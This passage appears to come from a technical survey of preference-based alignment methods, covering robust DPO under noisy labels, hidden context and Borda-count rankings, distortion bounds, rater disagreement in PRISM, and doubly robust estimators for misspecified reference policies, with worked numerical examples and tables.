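For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, and with good coverage, they prove that robust DPO's shortfall in reward is at most of order (1/(1 − 2ε))√(d/n). Compared with data without flips, keeping this bound constant takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%. In tests on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, robust DPO withstood injected flips better than ordinary DPO or label smoothing. The injected flips match the method's assumption about noise,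 so these tests do not show how well it works with real raters.

The theory also assumes ε is known. A developer cannot estimate ε from a single pair, since a 64% win rate fits a gap of 0.57 with no flips as well as a gap of 1 with 20% flips. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε by cross-validation. If the developer mistook differing values for noise, treating the 30% who strongly prefer B as flipped labels and setting ε to 0.3, the fitted gap in favour of A would grow from 0.48 to 1.33.

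### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which spares most users a small annoyance but greatly harms poorer students.

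They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit to such data ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another drawn at random. This follows from the condition in the previous section that the fit reproduces each response's number of wins. When all pairs are equally frequent, the fitted wins of response i are Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), which increases with rᵢ, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward.

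The Borda order matches the order of average utility if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons alone. In the example with A and B, a 62% win rate for A could come from the divided population, in which B has the higher average utility, or from a population in which everyone prefers A by 0.48.

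As with cyclic preferences, the ranking also depends on which responses raters happen to compare. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of rater:

| Response | Utility for type 1 | Utility for type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| y₂ | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| y₃ | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

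If y₃ makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common, DPO ranks y₂ above y₁. At 4% it ranks y₁ above y₂, even with unlimited data.

Shirali and colleagues also show that the Borda count can favour a mediocre compromise. In their example, one type of rater strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility, but DPO ranks them first. But the effect on a trained policy may be small. The fitted reward for medium summaries is only 0.013 above the others, so with β = 1 the policy would barely differ from a uniform reference.

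Raters can also exploit the rule. Under a Borda count, someone who ranks A first, B second and C last may help A by dishonestly choosing C over B.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. The share of the variation in scores that the response explains, r², should fall when hidden context matters. They tested this on Anthropic's dataset, in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. One version of the model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined.

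Using the distribution of scores can also make a reward model more cautious. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher on 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. However, a low r² does not identify the cause of disagreement, because ordinary inconsistency also widens the distribution.

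### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion, which is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means the method could lose half the achievable utility. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and every rater follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same sharpness s, so someone who values y₁ at 1 and y₂ at 0 picks y₁ with probability σ(s). They analyse one prompt at a time, assuming unlimited comparisons and a policy that can take any form within a fixed KL divergence of the reference.

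Their results are in terms of

D(s) = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

which is close to s/2 when s is large.

| Method | Worst-case distortion, no KL limit | Worst-case distortion, with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per rater | At least D(s) | At least D(s) |
| Nash learning | D(s) | D(s) |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about s for large s, at most D(s)² | Can grow exponentially with s |

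No method can find the response with the highest average utility when every pair of responses splits the raters evenly, because each label is then equally likely to favour either response. This can happen when a few raters value one response at 1 and every other response at 0, while most raters slightly prefer the others.

If a rater would choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, s is about 4.6 and D(s) about 2.34. Nash learning, the game-based method from the previous section, then guarantees at least 43% of the best achievable average utility, while RLHF without a KL limit guarantees only 18%.

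RLHF's exponential losses come from a mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy. In Gölz and colleagues' construction, raters mostly compare responses a and b with a third response, c, which the reference policy almost never produces. Because a tiny minority love b, it beats c slightly more often than a does, so b gets the higher reward even though a has far higher average utility. The KL limit keeps the policy away from c, and the policy settles on b. RLHF's distortion can be unbounded when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently from the same distribution. When the reference policy also generated the compared responses, as much theory assumes, the worst-case distortion is at least about s, but how much larger it can be remains an open question.

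Nash learning has a better guarantee than RLHF, but it does not always find a better response. To put the example with A and B on their scale, let s = 10, so that the majority values A at 0.2 and B at 0, and the minority values B at 1 and A at 0. Average utility is 0.14 for A and 0.30 for B. A wins 62% of comparisons, so without a KL limit RLHF and Nash learning both always choose A and have a distortion of 2.1.

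A policy can do better if it knows something about the user. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the bound D(s) to every group in a list that the developer fixes in advance, measuring each group's distortion against the best single policy for that group. Groups may overlap, so training a separate policy for each would not determine which one to use for someone who belongs to several. The paper's algorithm uses one comparison per user to learn a single policy that takes all of a user's memberships into account. The error for a group shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from its members and grows very slowly with the number of groups. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

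They tested the method with people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Four fixed options are very different from open-ended text, and the method requires data on which group each user belongs to, both in training and in use.

### Disagreement in PRISM

Most preference datasets record too little about raters to study any of this, but PRISM, the source of the earlier example about South Africa's president, is an exception. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations between its 1,500 participants and 21 language models. Participants used a slider to rate replies from up to four models to their opening prompt, and the researchers recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100. An anonymous identifier links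 each rating to a survey of the participant's background and views.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama 7B fell seven places among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those from Africa. Some of this variation is sampling noise, since random groups of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. It also reflects what people chose to talk about, as Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects and poorly in unguided conversations. But raters still disagreed when they had asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists.

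Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. When the group was 100 white Americans rather than 100 representative Americans, the American sample as a whole appeared to do better, but non-white participants did worse. Preferences in the American sample overlapped a good deal, but even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

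The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people, so it probably understates the range of views worldwide.

### What to estimate

The choice of target changes the best policy even in the example with A and B. The table omits the KL penalty and gives each rater's less preferred response a utility of zero.

| Target | Best policy | Data needed |
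|---|---|---|
| Average utility | Always B | Several labels per rater, and a common scale |
| Utility within each subgroup | A for the majority, B for the minority | Group membership, in training and in use |
| Personal utility | Each user's own favourite | Many labels per person, or traits that predict preferences |
| Utility of the worst-off group | A with probability 0.83, B with 0.17 | A reward model for each group, and a common zero |

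Average utility is the natural choice for a single shared policy, but it cannot be identified from anonymous labels. Shirali and colleagues show that two labels from each rater are enough for an approximate correction to DPO, because they reveal how much raters differ. In the example, people who judged the same pair twice would give the same answer 85% of the time, compared with 53% if everyone had the same mild preference for A. If every type of rater labels every pair, minimising a suitable loss converges to the right policy, but that loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They also prove that no such loss for training the policy directly can use the remaining pairs, so an efficient method has to fit separate reward models.

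Labels cannot separate strong preferences from reliable ones. Suppose the 30% who favour B prefer it by only 2 units but have κ = 5. Every choice probability stays the same, so more labels from each person would not reveal the difference, but average utility now favours A by 0.8. Gölz and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming equal sharpness for everyone. PRISM's ratings do not solve it, because one person's 80 may be another's 60. Even where intensity is measurable, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving it full weight could give control to people with extreme views.

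Estimating rewards by subgroup protects minorities whose preferences a pooled reward would poorly reflect. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trained a single reward model on labels from two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. The model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were equal in size, but with 42% accuracy, worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times as large.

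If nobody has recorded which group each rater belongs to, an algorithm can infer the groups from rater identifiers. Chakraborty and colleagues assign each rater to whichever of several reward models best explains that rater's choices, refit the models, and repeat. This recovered their simulated groups perfectly, but real raters may not fall into such neat clusters. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) sorted 21 raters of summaries into two clusters. The clusters' separate reward models were 53.2% and 52.7% accurate, compared with 52.1% for the pooled model. All three accuracies are too close to chance to show much about whether the raters had different values.

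To protect the worst-off group, Chakraborty and colleagues repeatedly find the group with the lowest expected reward and train the policy on that group's reward model. In one of their tests, the resulting policy beat the starting model 60% of the time by the minority's standards, compared with 45% for ordinary RLHF on the ten-to-one data. By the majority's standards, it won 57.5% of the time, compared with 55% for ordinary RLHF. GPT-4 judged the responses, and the test used only 50 prompts.

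Shirali and colleagues object that this target is not well defined, because comparisons do not determine the zero point of each group's reward. Adding 5 to both of the majority's utilities cuts the best probability of A from 0.83 to 0.42. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards gives a best policy that does not depend on such shifts. A developer could set the zero point by measuring each group's gain over the reference policy. But in the example, any move away from a uniform reference would hurt one group, so the policy would never change.

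Sometimes all raters are trying to meet the same standard, such as factual accuracy. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares M raters with one ideal judge over K rounds of training. Each rater's choice probabilities may differ from the judge's by at most ω in total over all rounds. The best achievable total loss is roughly √(K/M) + ω, so extra raters reduce the random error but not the systematic error. A deviation of one percentage point per round adds up to ω = 100 over 10,000 rounds, which equals the random error with a single rater. Pooling the labels as if they were unbiased can raise the loss to about ω√K. This approach counts any departure from the ideal as error, so it is unsuitable where raters legitimately want different things.

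Personal reward models avoid combining people's preferences but have little data on each person. Liu and colleagues describe a model that shares information across people by setting the reward to vᵀΘφ(x, y), where v lists a person's traits, φ lists the features of the response, and Θ is a low-rank matrix, so a few patterns account for all the differences between people. With 20 traits, 4,096 features and five patterns, the model has about 20,600 weights to estimate, whereas separate linear rewards for PRISM's 1,500 participants would have over six million.

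Personalisation also removes a check on what people ask for. Shirali and colleagues suggest that a shared policy may be preferable where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Kirk and colleagues point out that people may prefer things that conflict with the interests of others or harm themselves, such as a chatbot that acts as if it were human. With more labels, researchers could estimate such preferences more accurately, but they would still have to decide whether a model should satisfy them.

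## When the reference policy is wrong, and estimators that tolerate it

In most theory, the reference policy π_ref has three roles. It generates the responses that raters compare, serves as the reference point for the KL penalty, and appears in DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). In practice, different models may fill these roles, and a developer can also be mistaken about which model generated the responses.

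### How the three roles come apart

In the PRISM comparison about South Africa's president that Liu and colleagues show, Flan-T5-XXL generated one answer and GPT-4 the other. A developer training a third model on that comparison would normally use that model's initial version as the reference policy, even though it generated neither answer. Datasets that pool responses from many models have no single source.

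The starting model can also be only an approximation of the policy that produced the compared responses. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with competing summaries. The public starting model used in the paper was trained on a filtered part of the data, so its probabilities differ from those of the policy that produced the summaries.

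A developer can misestimate which policy wrote the responses, but the anchor is the developer's choice of which model the KL penalty should keep the trained policy close to. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, comparisons give the same reward differences whichever policy wrote the responses, as long as the dataset includes the responses that matter. Using an anchor other than the policy that wrote the responses is then an error only if the developer meant to use a different anchor, or if the method relies on the anchor having written the responses.

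Some recent theory distinguishes the anchor from the source of the responses. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses separate symbols for the anchor, the policy that generated the responses labelled by people, and the policy that generated the responses labelled by an AI judge. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) lets the data come from a source other than the anchor, provided that no pair of responses is vastly more likely under the anchor than in the dataset. That condition holds automatically when the anchor generated both responses.

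### DPO with a wrong reference

In the earlier example, the responses a1, a2 and a3 have true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The developer intends to use a uniform reference policy and β = 1, but the DPO loss uses reference probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

With unlimited comparisons, DPO still fits the raters' choices perfectly by making the implicit reward of a2 exceed that of a1 by 1. Under the uniform reference, the policy would have to produce a2 about 2.72 times as often as a1. The assumed reference makes a1 twice as likely as a2, so the ratio only has to be about 1.36.

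| Response | Assumed π_ref | Assumed π_ref × exp(r) | Policy that DPO returns | Intended π⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.50 | 1.36 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| a2 | 0.25 | 1.85 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| a3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Mean reward falls from 1.58 to 1.46. More comparisons would not help, and held-out comparisons would not reveal the problem, because the model already predicts them as well as possible.

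A wrong reference can also raise the reward. If the assumed probabilities were 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, mean reward would rise to 1.74, but the policy would move further from the uniform policy than the developer intended. The policy in the table is the best possible one for a developer who does want to stay near 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

Two-stage RLHF would return the same policy if its KL penalty used the same wrong reference policy. But its reward model does not depend on the reference policy, so a developer who discovered the mistake could keep the reward model and repeat only the second stage.

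### Choosing the reference, or leaving it out

Since the anchor is a choice, researchers have tried to find better anchors. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the usual anchor can limit a policy because it is the model that DPO is supposed to improve.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more specific problem, which is that DPO can give a comparison little weight even though the policy still favours the rejected response. Suppose β = 1, the reference is e³ ≈ 20 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the preferred one, and training has cut this ratio to e ≈ 2.7 for the policy. DPO gives the comparison a weight of only σ(−2) ≈ 0.12, because the policy has already improved a lot on the reference. A loss without the reference would give it a weight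 of σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

Yuan and colleagues found that the reference favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 comparisons, even when the reference had already undergone preference training. Their method, hybrid DPO, treats the reference as neutral on these pairs and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged.

Whether DPO is wrong here depends on the purpose of the reference policy. Under a KL penalty, a strong enough preference in the reference should persist in the optimal policy. With the assumed reference in the example and β = 2, the optimal policy still produces a1 about 1.2 times as often as a2. A developer who dislikes that outcome can use a smaller β or a different reference. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method could amplify label noise, because sometimes the reference is right and the label is wrong.

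Other losses drop the reference. The simplest replaces the implicit reward with β log π, which amounts to choosing a uniform reference. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes contrastive preference optimization (CPO) this way. With a uniform reference, the KL penalty becomes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. A uniform distribution over strings of tokens gives gibberish the same probability as English, so it is an odd reference for a language model. In practice, models trained with these losses probably stay fluent because training starts from a fluent model and changes it only a little.

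Yuan and colleagues compared several approaches on UltraFeedback. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, for two models previously trained only to imitate example conversations.

| Method | Use of the reference | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed | 22.6% | 24.3% |
| Trust-region DPO | Updated during training | 24.9% | 31.8% |
| CPO | None | 13.1% | 22.3% |
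| SimPO | None | 27.3% | 30.7% |
| Hybrid DPO | Neutral where it favours the rejected response | 32.8% | 34.7% |

CPO and SimPO both omit the reference, yet one did worse than DPO and the other did better, so the other details of the loss must matter a great deal. The strength of the penalty matters too. The 2024 study of reference policies found that DPO with the best penalty strength outperformed ORPO, which also omits the reference, although earlier comparisons had favoured ORPO.

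Hybrid DPO's lead also has several causes, since this version used a better reference and required a larger margin between the two responses. On the Llama models it beat standard DPO by 8.9 points on average, and removing those two additions lowered its score by 4.2 points.

### Three ways to estimate a win rate

Xu and colleagues take a different approach, which is to design an estimator that can tolerate a wrong reference. They aim to maximise a policy's total preference, the probability that a rater prefers its response to one from π_ref:

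p(π) = E[g(x, y, y′)], with y drawn from π and y′ from π_ref.

Here g(x, y, y′) is the true probability that a rater prefers y to y′. This is the objective of identity preference optimization (IPO) with the reference policy as the opponent, so it does not require the Bradley–Terry model. However, the dataset contains only comparisons between two responses from π_ref, and none with responses from π.

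The direct method fills the gap with a fitted preference model ĝ. For each prompt in the dataset, it samples responses from π and uses ĝ to predict how often they would beat the two recorded responses, y₁ and y₂:

p̂_direct = average of ½ E[ĝ(x, y, y₁) + ĝ(x, y, y₂)], with y drawn from π.

If ĝ is wrong, so is the estimate.

Importance sampling uses the real labels and reweights them. Let z be 1 if the rater preferred y₁ and 0 otherwise, and let w(y) = π(y|x)/π̂_ref(y|x), where π̂_ref is the developer's estimate of the source. Then

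p̂_importance = average of ½ [w(y₁) z + w(y₂)(1 − z)].

A response that π would produce three times as often as the reference policy gets a weight of three. This weighting needs no preference model, but the weights are wrong if π̂_ref is wrong.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the labels to correct it:

p̂_robust = p̂_direct + average of ½ [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] [z − ĝ(x, y₁, y₂)].

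The last bracket is the preference model's error on an actual comparison. If ĝ is right, these errors average to zero, so wrong weights add no bias. If the weights are right, the correction cancels the direct method's bias on average.

The same idea is well established in causal inference, where researchers combine a model of who receives a treatment with a model of how patients respond, and need only one of the two to be right. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) had already applied it to language models trained on numerical ratings of single texts. When researchers assign texts to readers at random, they know the probability of each assignment, so the weights are right by design. Xu and colleagues extend the method to comparisons.

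In the three-response example, take the policy that always answers a2. Against a uniform reference, it beats a1 73% of the time, ties with itself and beats a3 88% of the time, so its total preference is 0.70. Suppose the wrong preference model predicts 0.5 for every pair, and the wrong reference again gives a2 a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.33, which raises its weight from 3 to 4. With unlimited data, the estimates are:

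| Estimator | Both right | Only ĝ wrong | Only π̂_ref wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Importance sampling | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Doubly robust | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The last entry shows why the bias is a product. The preference model is off by 0.20 on average for comparisons that involve a2, and the weight is too large by a third, so the correction overshoots by a third of 0.20, or 0.07. In general, the bias is the average of the error in the weights multiplied by the error in ĝ. Xu and colleagues prove that it is at most a constant times

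‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖ · ‖ĝ − g‖,

where each factor is a root-mean-square error. If this product shrinks faster than 1/√n and both errors go to zero, the estimator's mean squared error approaches the semiparametric efficiency bound, the lowest that any well-behaved estimator can achieve without further assumptions about the form of the preferences.

### From the estimate to a policy

Doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO) chooses the policy that maximises p̂_robust(π) − β KL(π ‖ π̂_ref). To compare it with other methods, Xu and colleagues assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds and bound how far each method's expected reward falls short of the best policy's. The table gives the main terms of these bounds, without constants, where e_π is the error in the reference policy, e_r is the error in the fitted reward, v is the complexity of the set of policies, and c is the smallest reward gap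 between the best and second-best responses to any prompt.

| Method | Effect of the KL penalty | Finite data | Errors in the fitted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage RLHF with PPO | β | √(v/n) | e_r |
| DPO | exp(−c/β) | √(v/n)/β | e_π |
| DRPO | β | √(v/n) | e_π · e_r |

If both errors shrink in proportion to n^(−1/4), each is about 0.1 at 10,000 comparisons, while their product is about 0.01.

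These are upper bounds, so a smaller bound does not prove that a method does better on a given problem. Xu and colleagues argue that the bounds are tight, and that a fixed error in the reference leaves DPO with a fixed loss. In the three-response example, however, the loss from the wrong reference disappears as β falls. At β = 0.5, the wrong reference lowers mean reward from 1.85 to 1.76, but at β = 0.1 it changes mean reward by less than 0.001, because the policy chooses a2 almost every time under either reference. The loss can persist as β falls only if the policy is too limited to make up for the wrong reference.

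A wrong reference policy affects DRPO to some extent too, because its KL penalty also contains π̂_ref. If the preference model is right but the reference policy is misspecified as 0.50, 0.25, 0.25, then at β = 0.1 DRPO's mean reward is 1.77, compared with 1.86 under the right reference. The double robustness guarantee therefore requires β to approach zero as the dataset grows.

The proofs also assume coverage, meaning here that the ratios of π to π_ref and of π to π̂_ref stay below a fixed limit. They further assume that the developer fits ĝ and π̂_ref on different data from the comparisons used in the estimator. Otherwise the preference model could memorise the labels, which would make its errors look smaller than they are and weaken the correction. A developer with only one dataset can split it in two, fit the models on one part and apply the correction on the other, then swap the parts.

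### Tests of the doubly robust method

Xu and colleagues first tested the estimator on a task where they knew the true value. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on IMDb film reviews, had it complete reviews from their opening words, and generated preference labels from a sentiment classifier using the Bradley–Terry model. They then trained a second policy with DPO. They sampled from both policies on 25,000 prompts and found that the second policy's total preference over the first was 0.681.

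The task was to recover this number from comparisons between the first policy's responses. The wrong preference model gave random probabilities, and the wrong reference policy was the language model before fine-tuning. Across 500 simulations, the estimator with both models wrong had by far the largest error and improved little beyond 800 comparisons. Getting either model right reduced the error substantially, and with both right the error was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons.

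They repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter model. The table lists typical errors, which are the square roots of their mean squared errors.

| Comparisons | Both right | Only ĝ wrong | Only π̂_ref wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 3,000 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The order agrees with the theory. However, in the column with the right reference and random guesses for preferences, the error was 0.13 at both 2,000 and 3,000 comparisons, when it should have kept falling towards zero. A likely reason is that the researchers capped the probability ratios at 100, which makes the capped weights too small and leaves the correction incomplete however much data there is.

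They then trained policies on real comparisons. On TL;DR, where the reference policy was probably wrong, DRPO clearly outperformed PPO and DPO. It also beat seven other methods, with win rates from 57.5% against ORPO to 98.5% against IPO. On HH, Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, the Bradley–Terry assumption was more doubtful than the reference policy. DRPO did best there with a general preference model. With a Bradley–Terry model, it beat PPO 57% of the time and was about level with DPO. On the more varied prompts of AlpacaEval 2, DRPO did about as well as versions of DPO designed for noisy labels.

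These results are weaker evidence for double robustness than the IMDb test. DRPO samples new responses from the policy throughout training and scores them with a preference model, whereas DPO uses only the fixed dataset. DRPO's advantage over DPO could come from the extra samples rather than the correction. The comparison with PPO on HH is fairer because both methods used the same Bradley–Terry preference model, but DRPO's advantage there was modest.

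All the verdicts also came from language models, with GPT-4o mini judging responses to the datasets' own prompts and GPT-4 Turbo judging those on AlpacaEval 2. For TL;DR, the judge's instructions were to prefer the shorter summary if it was clear and kept the main idea, a rule that may not match the preferences of the people who labelled the training data.

### Using a known reference to reduce variance

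Ye and colleagues consider the opposite situation, in which the developer knows the reference policy, because the model being trained wrote the responses, but the reward model is misspecified. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), keeps the simple reward model and adds a more flexible auxiliary preference model.

Let ℓ be the ordinary loss for a labelled pair. Let ℓ̄ be the loss for a pair averaged over its two possible labels, with the auxiliary model supplying their probabilities. For each comparison, VRPO minimises

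ℓ(recorded pair, its label) − ℓ̄(recorded pair) + E[ℓ̄(new pair)],

where the reference policy generates the new pairs for the same prompt. New pairs cost no human labour, so the developer can average over many of them. If the reference is right, the last two terms cancel on average, and VRPO aims at the same reward function as the ordinary loss.

As the section on Bradley–Terry models explained, a misspecified model can be wrong about individual pairs as long as the errors cancel overall. Its fit therefore depends on which pairs happen to be in the dataset, even if every label is typical. VRPO's benefit comes from averaging this variation away. If the reward model is correct, the expected gradient at the true reward is zero for every pair, so this variation doesn't arise. Ye and colleagues prove that VRPO reduces variance when the model is misspecified but brings no gain in large samples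 when it is correct. A poor auxiliary model can cancel out the benefit.

The method therefore does not remove misspecification. VRPO is also doubly robust, but only when the reward model is correctly specified. It then finds the right reward if either the reference policy or the auxiliary model is right.

In an IMDb test where the highest possible reward was 1, VRPO's reward was about 0.95 when both the reference and the auxiliary model were right, between 0.8 and 0.95 when one was right, and less than 0.8 when neither was. On HH, GPT-based judges preferred its responses to DPO's about 80% of the time. Ye and colleagues built this version of VRPO on a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the preferred response is far enough ahead. DPO with the hinge loss alone did worse than standard DPO, so the loss does not explain the improvement. On TL;DR, where the reference was wrong, VRPO still beat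 DPO but by less.

### Long responses and two imperfect models

Importance sampling is hardest for long text, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. If a policy makes each token of a 100-token response 10% more likely than the reference policy does, the ratio for the whole response is 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 14,000, so one such comparison could dominate the estimate.

This can waste a lot of data. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.3 and varies independently from token to token. Over 100 tokens its variance adds up to 9, and the average squared weight is e⁹ ≈ 8,100. About 8,100 comparisons from the reference policy then carry as much information as one comparison that involves a response from the new policy.

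To reduce this problem, Xu and colleagues keep the ratio between 0.04 and 2.5 when they train policies. A 100-token response reaches the upper limit if its tokens are, on average, only 0.9% more likely under the policy than under the reference. The limits make training more stable, but the correction no longer has the weights that the theorem requires, so the exact guarantee does not apply to the algorithm they ran.

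Small errors in the reference policy also compound over long responses. If π̂_ref gives each token a probability 1% too low, the weight of a 100-token response is 2.7 times too large. When the preference model predicts 0.5 for every pair, the correction does more harm than good once the weight is more than twice what it should be. For example, if the assumed reference gave a2 a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.33, the doubly robust estimate would be 1.18, which is impossible for a probability. The direct method's estimate of 0.50 would be closer to the true value of 0.70. The product of the two errors is reassuring only if both errors are small over whole responses.

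Some problems need two ratios. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) studies a policy that samples N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Its doubly robust formula for estimating that policy's win rate against an arbitrary opponent reweights both responses in each recorded pair, so two ratios of 50 multiply to give a weight of 2,500. DRPO needs only one ratio per response because its opponent is the policy that generated the data.

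Xia and colleagues face the same difficulty when they combine a small set of human labels with a large set from an AI judge. Their version of DPO computes the loss on the human-labelled pairs under both the judge's labels and the human ones, uses the difference to estimate the judge's bias, and subtracts this estimate from the loss on the AI-labelled data. If different models wrote the two sets of responses, each human-labelled pair must be weighted by the product of two probability ratios. These weights all equal 1 when the same model wrote both sets, so a developer can avoid the problem by having people label a random sample of the pairs that the AI judge labels.

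## When the policy or the reward model is too limited: DPO and two-stage RLHF compared

DPO can return a worse policy than two-stage RLHF even when the reference policy is right, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and comparisons are unlimited. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot set every response's probability independently. If it cannot represent the optimal policy π⋆, the two methods return different policies in its place.

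### Two ways to approximate the same policy

The RLHF objective equals −β KL(π ‖ π⋆) plus a constant, as shown in the first section. If the reward model is accurate, the second stage of RLHF therefore finds the available policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π⋆). This divergence penalises errors on the responses that the policy gives.

DPO measures closeness differently. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that, with unlimited labels, it finds the available policy that minimises

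Σ n(y, y′) KL( σ(r(y) − r(y′)) ‖ σ(r_π(y) − r_π(y′)) ),

where r is the true reward, r_π is the policy's implicit reward and n(y, y′) is the number of comparisons between y and y′. As in a misspecified Bradley–Terry fit, the result depends on which pairs the raters happened to compare, but here the limit comes from the policy class.

If the policy class contains π⋆, both distances can reach zero and the methods agree. With an accurate reward model, the methods are guaranteed to agree for every reward only if the policy class can express every distribution.

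In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a different condition, which is that the reference policy must not favour rejected responses so strongly that π⋆ favours them too. But as the first section showed, both methods reach π⋆ with any reference policy if the policy is unrestricted and labels are unlimited. Their condition therefore determines only whether π⋆ favours the responses that raters prefer.

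### A counterexample with three responses

Gopalan and colleagues' counterexample uses the rewards from the first section, 1 for a1, 2 for a2 and 0 for a3, with a uniform reference policy. The policy has one parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to (e^θ, e^−θ, 1). At β = 1 the implicit rewards are θ, −θ and 0. The implicit reward of a3 is always halfway between the other two, but its true reward is the lowest, so no value of θ matches the true rewards.

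Suppose raters compare only a1 with a3. They choose a1 73% of the time, and DPO matches this rate exactly with θ = 1. But raising θ also lowers the probability of a2, the best response. The policy gives a1, a2 and a3 probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and mean reward falls from 1.00 to 0.85.

In this extreme case a reward model would have no information about a2 either, so this is not quite a fair test of DPO against RLHF. Gopalan and colleagues include a few comparisons involving a2, in the proportions shown in the third row of the table. With unlimited labels, these are enough for an unrestricted reward model to learn all three rewards.

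| Method and comparisons | θ | Probabilities of a1, a2, a3 | Mean reward | Mean reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, only a1–a3 | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, a1–a3 ten times as common as each other pair | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
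| DPO, only a1–a2 | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Two-stage RLHF, all three rewards known | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

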